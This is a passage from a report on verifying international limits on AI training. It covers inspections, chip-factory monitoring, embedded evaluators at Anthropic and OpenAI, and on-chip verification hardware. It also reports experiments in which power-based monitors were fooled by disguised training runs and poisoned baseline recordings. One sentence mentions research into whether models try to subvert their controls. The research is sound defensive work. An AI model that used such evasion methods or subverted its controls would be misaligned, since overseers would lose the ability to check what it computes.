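The limit on training matters much more. The next table gives Shavit's calculation of how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end.

| Size of run | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
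| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch any training run of 10^25 FLOP in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each could check 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But the world's chip stock is growing quickly. The *AI 2040* scenario projects 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029, nearly seven times the total capacity in Shavit's example. The same calculation gives about 1,550 inspectors for a limit of 10^25 FLOP and 155 for 10^26.

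The staffing looks manageable at the higher limit, but the scheme has two large gaps. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and owners may be unable to add them. The chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the recording software to tell it apart from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to stay outside the scheme, and an owner who wanted to cheat would use those. Inspectors might limit the connections between exempt chips, but would then have to check that the owner had not rewired them.

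### Chip factories

Inspectors at a chip factory can count chips before anyone hides them. Few companies make advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory or the most advanced lithography machines, so inspectors have few places to watch. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, and Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants use it. In 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range used for efficient AI training.

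Cameras could film the key machines while inspectors count the finished wafers, the silicon discs that each hold many chips. Other plants then cut up the wafers, test the pieces and package them with memory. These plants are less concentrated, so Shavit wants secure transport between them and a record of every handover. If chips disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Finally, a register would link each chip's number to its owner.

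Scher and colleagues would also monitor memory production as a cross-check on declared chip output. A manufacturer that had received more high-bandwidth memory than its declared output required would have to explain where the excess went. AI chips also contain a large amount of this memory, which helps inspectors distinguish them from phone chips that a plant may make with the same processes. Under the draft treaty, any plant that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips.

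Factory inspections cannot find chips made before the agreement, and counting a factory's output does not show who ends up with the chips. Huawei, for example, obtained 3 million dies from TSMC through a proxy, in what looked like an ordinary sale. Inspectors would therefore have to follow chips until they are installed at a declared site. They would also need to know about every new factory, which other countries could detect by tracking sales of lithography machines. China's growing domestic chip industry would need a separate group of inspectors.

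Taiwan poses a political problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

### Interviews and documents at AI developers

Developers' staff and documents can reveal the purpose of a training run, which chip records may not show. The draft treaty requires approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP that it doesn't ban outright, a threshold far below the one in the example agreement. The developer must first show inspectors all its training code and data and estimate the total computing the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then both approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only methods from an approved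 list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

Inspectors could also interview researchers and compare their accounts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical to the most advanced models. An inspectorate could plausibly talk to all of them and keep track of where they work. If several well-known researchers left their jobs and disappeared from public view, that could suggest a secret project.

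Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of interviews as unclear because it depends on how well people lie. The draft treaty lets the researcher's own government supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects researchers from pressure by foreign inspectors, but few would report a secret government project in front of an official from that government.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

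In late 2026 two American AI companies began to admit outside evaluators to their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged in September to give them ongoing access similar to an employee's. In an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he compared this to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The six evaluators can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, and the company cannot veto their published analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to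 Internal AI Tools*.

OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which OpenAI described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

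OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of the promise. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo Research said in December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and that this could prevent a definite conclusion.

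These arrangements depend on the consent of the company, which chooses the evaluators, negotiates what they may see and can end the arrangement. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A treaty would give inspectors rights that a company could not withdraw, although its government could still refuse to honour them.

Inspectors from a rival state would also have different loyalties. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially, but it doesn't have to worry that METR will pass its secrets to a foreign military, so it can show METR material it would never show a Chinese inspector. Treaty inspectors would probably have stronger legal rights than METR but see less.

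Another difference is that the evaluators study how models behave and whether safeguards work, and do not search for undeclared chips or training runs. Treaty inspectors could still use some of their methods. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims by the developer, much as treaty inspectors would test a declaration. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research explain publicly how its access was limited. A treaty inspectorate would need the same right, because a report of "no violation found" means little if the host kept inspectors away from the relevant records.

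### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Inspections are easier when there are fewer sites. Under the draft treaty, states would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely. States would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

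This would simplify inspectors' work outside the declared sites, because any large cluster they found there would be a violation, whatever it was doing. Scher and colleagues believe gathering chips is currently the only feasible option short of destroying them, because today's chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, they expect the smallest clusters to be the hardest to find.

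If inspectors cannot tell whether a declared site is following the rules, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch off its chips. Inspectors then only have to confirm that the chips stay off, which they can do with power meters and regular visits, without seeing any code. This is probably the most reliable check in the design, but also the most burdensome for the owner, who loses all use of the hardware. That loss gives owners a strong reason to help develop better verification methods.

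The draft treaty has a serious weakness, because the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. They are initially the only members of its executive council, and challenge inspections need the agreement of both. Each can also veto the decisions of the technical body that would order a shutdown. If one of them blocked an inspection, the other would learn something from the refusal, which Shavit compares to a company refusing a financial audit, but it would not have proof. When the council does approve a challenge inspection, the suspected state has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Each country can receive up to 20 of these inspections a year.

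Military and intelligence sites are another weak point. The draft treaty allows less physical access and more automated monitoring there, although a state might well choose such a site for a forbidden run. A complete list of locations would also help a rival plan an attack. Scher and colleagues think that knowing the locations would help deter violations, because states could disable the chips more easily. A government that feared a surprise attack might therefore want to keep some chips off the list.

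### Protecting secrets from inspectors

The most common objection to inspections is that a rival's inspectors could steal secrets. The weights of a leading model fit on a single drive, and a network tap might copy the data and code that pass between chips. Designers have proposed several protections.

Managed access, a practice from chemical weapons inspections, lets the host control what inspectors see while still giving them enough access to do their job. In a data centre, the owner could cover screens, choose the route and accompany the inspectors. The draft treaty requires supervision and a log whenever inspectors look at training data, and forbids them to take data or storage devices away. Managed access works well for counting chips and checking seals, but less well for reading code, because an inspector can remember a good idea. The draft treaty's ban on new methods would reduce this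 problem, since approved code should contain only techniques that both sides already know. Under an agreement that limited only the size of training runs, the code could reveal a developer's most valuable discoveries.

A second kind of protection is equipment that both sides have vetted. The owner needs to know that a tap does not secretly transmit what it records, and the inspectors that it records everything it should. The two sides could build a batch of devices together, take some apart at random so that neither could predict which ones the other would examine, and install the rest. Both would still have to guard the devices afterwards, and an attack that neither had thought of could turn a tap into a spying tool. Power meters carry less risk because they record much less.

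The trusted cluster handles the most sensitive material and reports only whether a test passed, so inspectors can check a training run without seeing the weights or the data. But the owner worries that the cluster will leak its model, while the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged it to approve a false history. A neutral country could run the cluster, or both sides could guard it together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". The two sides might also need a separate cluster for each type of chip, and the inspectors would have to trust hardware that a company from the rival country may have designed.

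## Designs for verification built into AI chips

A chip can record its own code, data and operations, while inspectors using network taps and power meters have to infer them from outside. Baker and colleagues therefore think on-chip mechanisms could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification method. But the state under suspicion owns the chips and may also have designed them. A workable design must therefore protect the evidence from the chip's owner. It must also protect the owner from whoever controls the chip's functions.

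### The building blocks

On-chip verification starts with a secret key, a long random number that each chip keeps in protected memory. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret key. If the verifier has a list of public keys, one per chip, a signed message shows which chip sent it. An owner who copied the secret key could sign false messages on any computer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a defence in which the chip derives its key from tiny physical differences in its hardware, so an attacker cannot simply scan the memory for it.

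With secure boot, a chip checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that operates the device, each time it starts. It loads the firmware only if an approved party, normally the manufacturer, has signed it. Rollback protection prevents the owner from going back to an older signed version with known flaws. Under an agreement, the approved firmware would also record or limit the chip's work. Many chips let the owner turn secure boot off, so the verifier would need firmware that removes this option, or a counter that records how long the chip ran without approved firmware.

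Attestation lets an outsider check what software a chip has loaded. The chip computes a hash of its software and signs the hash, which the verifier compares with the hash of the approved version. The verifier also sends a new random number each time, and the chip includes it in the signed answer so that the owner cannot record a good answer and send it again later.

Confidential computing lets two parties run a program on their combined data without showing that data to each other. For example, the United States could supply a secret safety test and China the weights of a model. Both would read the program in advance, and would release their encrypted files only to hardware that had attested to running exactly that program. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", very little other information can leak. Baker and colleagues regard confidential computing as useful but optional for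 on-chip verification, and secure boot as essential. NVIDIA, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing.

All of these functions fail if the owner can open the chip and change it unnoticed. A tamper-evident casing shows when someone has tried to open it, and inspectors then examine a random sample of chips for damage. Petrie and Aarne consider this enough for checking past work. A promise about future work requires a casing that also responds to tampering, because a state that had decided to break the agreement openly would not care about leaving marks. Sensors in the casing would trigger a circuit that erases the key or destroys the chip with a surge of voltage. One example is a fine mesh of wires whose electrical resistance changes when cut. A battery would keep the sensors working while the chip was unplugged.

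### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its location by answering quickly. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A signal can travel at most 2,000 km through fibre in 10 milliseconds, so a chip with a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and both the network and the chip need time to process the message. A cautious verifier might use the speed of light in a vacuum, which radio links nearly reach, and assume the chip could be up to 1,500 km away.

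A chip's owner can delay its answer but cannot make it arrive faster than light. A fast answer therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may also come from a nearby chip whose owner delayed it. If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China, but it could easily be in Malaysia.

With several landmarks, each answer gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applied this method to a rented machine and 11 false locations around the world. The measured times ruled out nine of the false locations and were consistent with the true one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative that uses past measurements from each landmark to calculate the most likely location. This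 can give a smaller area, but an owner could distort the estimate by adding delays. Internet providers could supply maps of their networks as a further check.

The method depends on the secret key staying in the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an owner who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A small computer beside the landmark could then respond in place of a chip on another continent.

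Researchers have developed location checks mainly for export controls, which depend on the country a chip is in. An agreement between rivals would also have to detect movements within a country. If China moved 10,000 chips from a declared site to a secret building 100 km away, a landmark 10 milliseconds away would not reveal the move. A landmark beside the declared site could require an answer within 0.2 milliseconds, which would show that the chip was within 20 km. The chip would have to sign its answer almost instantly, because every extra millisecond allowed adds 100 km to its possible distance. Inspectors would also have to install and guard that landmark on the rival's territory.

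Avellar points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because chips that are switched off cannot respond. Avellar suggests using the checks as a first alert, followed by a video inspection or a visit if something looks wrong. A treaty would need a similar rule for chips that stop responding, because the owner of a hidden cluster would disconnect it. After a set number of missed responses, the owner might have to show inspectors the chip or its remains.

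### From training code to a signed certificate

A location check does not show what a chip is computing. For that, Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, signed records of which code and data produced a result. Take the declared run from the previous section, 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. If the chips had all the necessary functions, the procedure could work as follows:

1. Secure boot loads system software that both states have approved, and the chips attest to it.
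2. The developer loads the training code and declares that the job is a training run. The declaration also specifies which parts of memory will hold the model's weights and which will hold the data.
3. The chips exchange certificates to confirm that all of them run the recording software. Otherwise the developer could add unapproved chips that did part of the work without leaving a record.
4. The keys in the AI chips and in the ordinary processors that manage them sign a record of the starting software. They also sign a temporary key, which then signs all code and data that the developer loads later.
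5. During the run, the system software compares the declaration with what the chips are doing. In training, for example, the chips regularly combine their updates to the weights, so the traffic between them should show this pattern.
6. At the end, the software signs a certificate that links the hashes of the code and data to the hash of the finished model, and states how many chip-hours the run used.

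The verifier could then check the full logs by hand, but this would expose the developer's secrets. Alternatively, a program both sides had approved could read the logs using confidential computing and report only whether the run matched its declaration and stayed within an agreed size.

A developer might also try to hide a run by deleting its certificate. To prevent this, each chip could keep a count of its certificates in memory that the owner cannot edit. The verifier could also add up the year's chip-hours, as inspectors would. At the slower training rate, the declared run uses 208 million of the site's 876 million chip-hours, so the owner would have to produce certificates for the remaining 668 million or show that the chips were idle.

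Step 5 is the hardest. The system software cannot assume that a file labelled "training data" contains training data, or that the cluster's output is what it appears to be. A developer could encode the weights of a forbidden model in a file that looks like the result of a harmless job, or generate training data inside the cluster so it never appears as an input. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an open problem. Non-AI jobs, such as physics simulations, would need separate rules.

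A treaty most needs workload attestation, on-chip FLOP counting, and hardware licences and off-switches, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists these among the mechanisms that still need research and development. The mechanisms it rates as more feasible mostly monitor chips or support administrative enforcement.

### Licences to keep running

Offline licensing can stop a violation, whereas a certificate can only reveal one. Each chip needs a licence, a short signed file that names the chip and states how long, or how much, it may compute. The firmware checks the signature and slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The owner can deliver the file by hand, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

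Licences could help with finding hidden data centres, the hardest task in verification. Chips in a secret building would stop working unless the owner obtained new licences for them. How much they could compute before then depends on the length of the licence. With 30 days left, 10,000 stolen H100s could perform about 10^25 FLOP at the slower training rate, a tenth of the limit in the example agreement. A hundred thousand could just exceed the limit, so a verifier worried about thefts on that scale would need shorter licences. The verifier must still find older chips that work without licences and make sure that no factory leaves the function out.

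Whoever holds the signing key, which might be the manufacturer, a regulator or an international body, can shut down the chips. A rival with this power could cripple services unrelated to the agreement by withholding licences during a crisis, or threaten to do so in trade talks. Anyone who stole the key could license hidden chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its executive council disable chips remotely if the council could not verify compliance. Having both the United States and China on the council would give each some protection from the other, but other countries that own chips would have none unless they also had a seat.

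Baker and colleagues describe a weaker version that doesn't give a rival a veto. A small, known group of the prover's own chips would issue the licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with that group. The prover could license any chip it liked, but the verifier would see how many licences it issued and could compare that number with the number of declared chips. The small group would be an attractive target for sabotage, so the prover would want to keep backups in secure places.

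### Limits on links between chips

Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. A manufacturer could limit such runs by allowing each chip to communicate at full speed only with a fixed set of other chips. Inspectors could impose a similar limit with cables and switches, as described in the previous section, but the on-chip version uses encryption, so moving the cables does not defeat it.

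Petrie and Aarne describe how such a cluster could form. The owner first declares which chips will send data to which others. A security processor on each device then either requests permission from an outside authority or looks up the partners' public keys in a stored table. It creates a temporary key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, to the approved partners. Other chips that received the data could not read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would use computing equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and that encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network would use about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could reduce this overhead.

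A fixed set of 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the slower rate. But several sets could work together over slow connections, using the distributed training methods described earlier, and a set with the same number of newer chips would take less time. The limit would also block legal training on large clusters, so developers would need a way to get larger sets approved.

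The manufacturer usually supplies the table of public keys. A dishonest manufacturer could leave out a rival's chips, which would stop them from joining a cluster, or add the keys of chips that don't follow the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors production should publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare the tables. If an outside authority approves each cluster instead, it learns how the owner's chips are arranged, which could be useful to a rival's military.

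Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include limits on the speed or delay of links, four include kill switches, and three include licences in firmware.

### Flexible guarantees: FlexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine the single-purpose mechanisms described so far in one programmable system. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, present it as a substitute for a trusted third party, since the great powers are unlikely to agree on an institution allowed to inspect their AI programmes closely. The design has a "guarantee processor", which monitors the AI chip and checks its work against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip from tampering.

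In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer that it can read. The processor can then determine which chips are working together without relying on what the AI chip reports. This helps identify a huge training run, because a single chip in one does much the same arithmetic as a chip doing something else. The processors on many chips could combine their records into one signed claim, for example that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or the code.

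Baker and colleagues class FlexHEG as an off-chip device, but a version that the manufacturer builds into the chip or seals to it counts here as on-chip.

What FlexHEG enforces depends on its configuration, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*:

| Configuration | What it enforces | Who controls it | Main danger of abuse |
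|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Nothing; the chip signs claims about its work | The owner decides which claims to show | The owner stops showing them and breaks the rules |
| Fixed set of rules | Blocks work that breaks the rules, equally for every user | Whoever must approve updates, possibly a group of states | The group adds rules that hurt a rival, or one member blocks a needed update |
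| Discretionary control | Whatever the controllers order, including a shutdown | One or more governments or an international body | The controllers disable a rival's chips at will |

If the chips only verified compliance, states would have to respond to violations by other means, such as sanctions. A fixed set of rules gives each state some assurance that its rival cannot single it out. Developers need updates to fix security flaws and adapt the rules, but the update process is the weak point. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block a chip if its owner had not installed an update for, say, three months. Any state whose approval is necessary for updates could then disable everyone's chips, including its own, by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a baseline set of rules that the chips would fall back on, which would also protect some uses permanently.

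The enclosure is hard to engineer because it has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip while keeping tools and probes away from the chip. A larger enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but technicians could not open it to replace a broken chip, so the owner would have to install spares in advance. Petrie and Aarne estimate that companies would normally tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2%, perhaps 5% if the law required it, and 20% if political leaders were strongly committed.

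*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on offline licences and fixed sets at the same time as FlexHEG. These simpler mechanisms could reduce risks sooner and later become part of the larger system.

### The chips already sold

Most existing chips lack these functions. Some recent ones have secure boot and confidential computing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these would withstand attack by a hostile state that had the chip in its own laboratory. A treaty that relied on better chips would also have to deal with millions of older ones.

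The usual reply is that the supply of computing power grows so fast that older chips soon make up a small share of it. If the supply grows 2.5-fold a year, it is 6.25 times as large after two years, so chips sold before that period would make up 16% of it (1 ÷ 6.25), or less if some had broken.

Recent data support this growth rate. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added by new sales each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its *Data Insights* also reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, older chips would make up 15% of total capacity after two years. Their share would be only 9% at the 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022 that Epoch AI estimated earlier, and 25% if capacity only doubled each year. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

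Old chips can make up a smaller share of the total without becoming fewer. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips with a total capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The next table projects this figure forward at 2.5-fold growth a year, assuming that every chip sold after the starting date has the new functions.

| All new chips have the functions from the end of | Older chips (H100-equivalents) | World total two years later | Share of older chips | Clusters of 10,000 they could fill |
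|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 125 million | 16% | 2,000 |
| 2026 | 50 million | 310 million | 16% | 5,000 |
| 2027 | 125 million | 780 million | 16% | 12,500 |

Each year of delay multiplies the number of older chips by 2.5, although their share two years later stays the same. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add built-in FlexHEG to all leading designs, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for the most advanced AI. That adds up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

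Whether old chips stop mattering also depends on the agreement. Aarne and Petrie argue that governing the most advanced models is enough, because the states with the most computing power can use their own AI to defend against weaker systems. But under an agreement with a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP, old chips still matter, because ten thousand H100s can exceed that limit within a year, however many better chips exist elsewhere.

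States could add some functions to the chips they already have. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on manufacturers' sales records, followed by a recall of part of the stock. Technicians could plug a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server, or replace the network card, which handles the data that leaves the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that one retrofitted version could be ready in less than two years. A firmware update would be faster, but it needs the chip designer's help and relies on whatever security the chip already has. Retrofitted parts are also easier to disconnect than built-in ones.

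Replacing the chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. States would therefore probably have to keep most older chips at declared sites under inspection until they wore out. None of these measures covers undeclared chips, and Aarne and Petrie accept that a census could not prove that a government has no secret data centres.

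### Chips from a rival's supplier

Even if new chips had every function, each state would still distrust chips that the other had designed. Such chips might contain a backdoor, a hidden function that lets someone bypass a device's normal controls. China might fear that a backdoor in an American chip could copy its models or shut down its data centres. The United States might fear that a Chinese chip could sign false reports on command. Both suspicions are reasonable. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

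Verification functions in NVIDIA's chips would not cover Huawei's site at Horinger, which runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and that most of this comes from domestic chipmakers and from foreign data centres that Chinese users reach over the internet. For on-chip verification to cover sites like Horinger, Huawei would have to build compatible functions into its chips, and the United States would have to be able to check those functions.

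Open designs could reduce the suspicion. The two states would need to publish only the design of the small part of the AI chip that handles keys, secure boot and reports. Aarne and Petrie cite open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which design security components for chips, and seL4, a small operating system core whose code has been mathematically proven to do what it should. Experts from both sides could examine such a design, or develop a new one together and justify each choice. Aarne and Petrie expect joint work to matter most for the enclosure, because physical security is a less mature science than encryption and is poorly suited to mathematical proof.

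An open design is useful only if the factory follows it. The verifier would take random chips, remove their layers one at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope to see whether the chip matches the published layout. A second check is whether the layout matches the circuit design, and a third is whether the design contains a backdoor. The third is essential because a backdoor in the shared design would be in every chip, and every sample would still match the layout. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by grinding many identical chips down to different layers and scanning them at the same time, or by scanning only the security components.

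Aarne and Petrie give the example of testing one finished device in every thousand. If a factory slipped 1,000 altered devices into its output, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 10,000 altered devices, enough for a training run that broke the limit, the chance would be more than 99.99%, provided that the scan recognised the change. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating but gives almost no protection against the theft of a model, which might require only one altered device. The factory could make such a theft harder by assigning devices to customers at random, so that an attacker would not know where the altered one would end up.

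Control of the signing keys would also have to change. The designer normally signs firmware updates, so a designer under government orders could replace honest firmware with a false version after inspectors had approved the chip. Baker and colleagues propose cancelling the designer's key and letting the verifier approve system software instead. The verifier could then approve false firmware against the owner's interests, which is a reason to require signatures from both sides. The two states would also need to produce the reference hashes for attestation together, because the verifier could not rely on hashes supplied by the designer.

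If the two sides could not agree on one design, each could supply its own guarantee processor for every device. Both processors would run the same checks, and the device would lock if their answers differed. A backdoor in one would then be useless without a matching one in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. A serious drawback is that either state could sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Adding a third processor would allow a majority to decide, but the rivals would have to find a third supplier that both accepted. They would still need an enclosure that both trusted, or two enclosures, one inside the other.

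## Tests, security failures and first uses of verification hardware

In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to test parts of these designs. Most tests used one chip or a small group of chips, and the researchers usually played both inspector and cheat.

### Recognising training from power readings

A chip's power use changes with the work it does, so a verifier might detect training without seeing any code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested this using readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. The readings were collected once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook about 3% of the other work for training.

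Over five rounds, the researchers disguised training in 20 ways, for instance by mixing it with inference (running a finished model) or by imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested the classifier on each disguise without first training it on examples of that disguise. It detected at least 90% of the training under 15 of the 20 disguises, but only 43% under the hardest, in which the cheat had studied the classifier and placed short updates to a small part of the model between long stretches of inference.

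These readings pass through software that the owner controls, so the owner could invent them or replay readings from a permitted job, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They therefore clamped their own current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

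Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, each time using a classifier trained on the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training. Mixing inference with small updates was again the most effective disguise, and the classifier detected only 48 to 88% of those recordings. Detection rose to at least 98% when the researchers added a rule based on the brief dip in power as a model's weights change. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a cheating developer would need more chips or more time.

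A classifier works less well when a cheater does something the inspectors did not expect. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that is trained only on the declared work and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, with a median detection delay of three seconds.

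The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, too little to show how often a busy chip would trigger false alarms. Even at that rate of one every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour if inspectors monitored each chip separately.

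The recordings of declared work are the monitor's weak point, because they come from the owner's chip. Some of them set the level at which the monitor raises an alarm. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor completely missed the best-disguised run. It still reacted to ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it only with ordinary training would have thought it was working. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

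An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a harmless physics simulation. The experiment also used a single model with 168 million weights. A real site might serve many models, and inspectors would have to record each kind of declared work.

One meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for a rhythm in a site's total power use. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and power falls during each exchange. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training from a five-minute recording. The false-alarm rate was 1%, or about three false alarms a day under constant observation.

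Only one of the eight simulated disguises worked well. It greatly varied how much work the chips did between exchanges. Its strongest form hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but combining a whole day's recordings exposed 87% of these runs, with false alarms on about 0.1% of days. In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93%. With that increase, work that would take 10,000 H100s 290 days would take about 560 days.

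These detection rates come entirely from simulated data. The simulation of training follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulation of inference themselves and have not compared it with a real site. Some permitted work, such as answering large batches of questions at once, might have a rhythm similar to that of training and trigger a false alarm.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

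Verifying a FLOP limit also requires an estimate of how much computing took place. Energy use is an imprecise measure because the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on NVIDIA A100 chips. The most energy-intensive 32-bit operations used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, about 25 times as much as 8-bit operations on zeros. A chip owner could therefore run the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work.

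Two things limit the hidden work: how much extra energy the owner could explain as honest work, and how much time the declared work leaves free on the chip. Suppose the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the A100 handles twice as fast. The measurements then give

- energy limit = 2.14 × h + 0.26
- time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

Here h is the declared work as a share of the chip's full 16-bit capacity, and the limits are multiples of that capacity. The hidden work cannot exceed the smaller limit. The worst case for the verifier is h = 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16. An owner who declared work equal to 42% of the chip's capacity could be hiding work equal to about 116% of that capacity, and power readings alone could not rule this out.

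The figure is deliberately pessimistic, because a real program might not achieve all the energy savings at once. A program that the researchers built for the purpose could hide at least 41%. With the most additional checks, including repeating the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%.

If the 5.9% result also held at a site with 100,000 H100s, that share of the site's peak capacity would be about 1.8 × 10^26 operations a year, more than the limit in the example agreement. Power readings are therefore more useful for spotting suspicious activity than for accounting for a year's computing.

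### Repeating work when results vary

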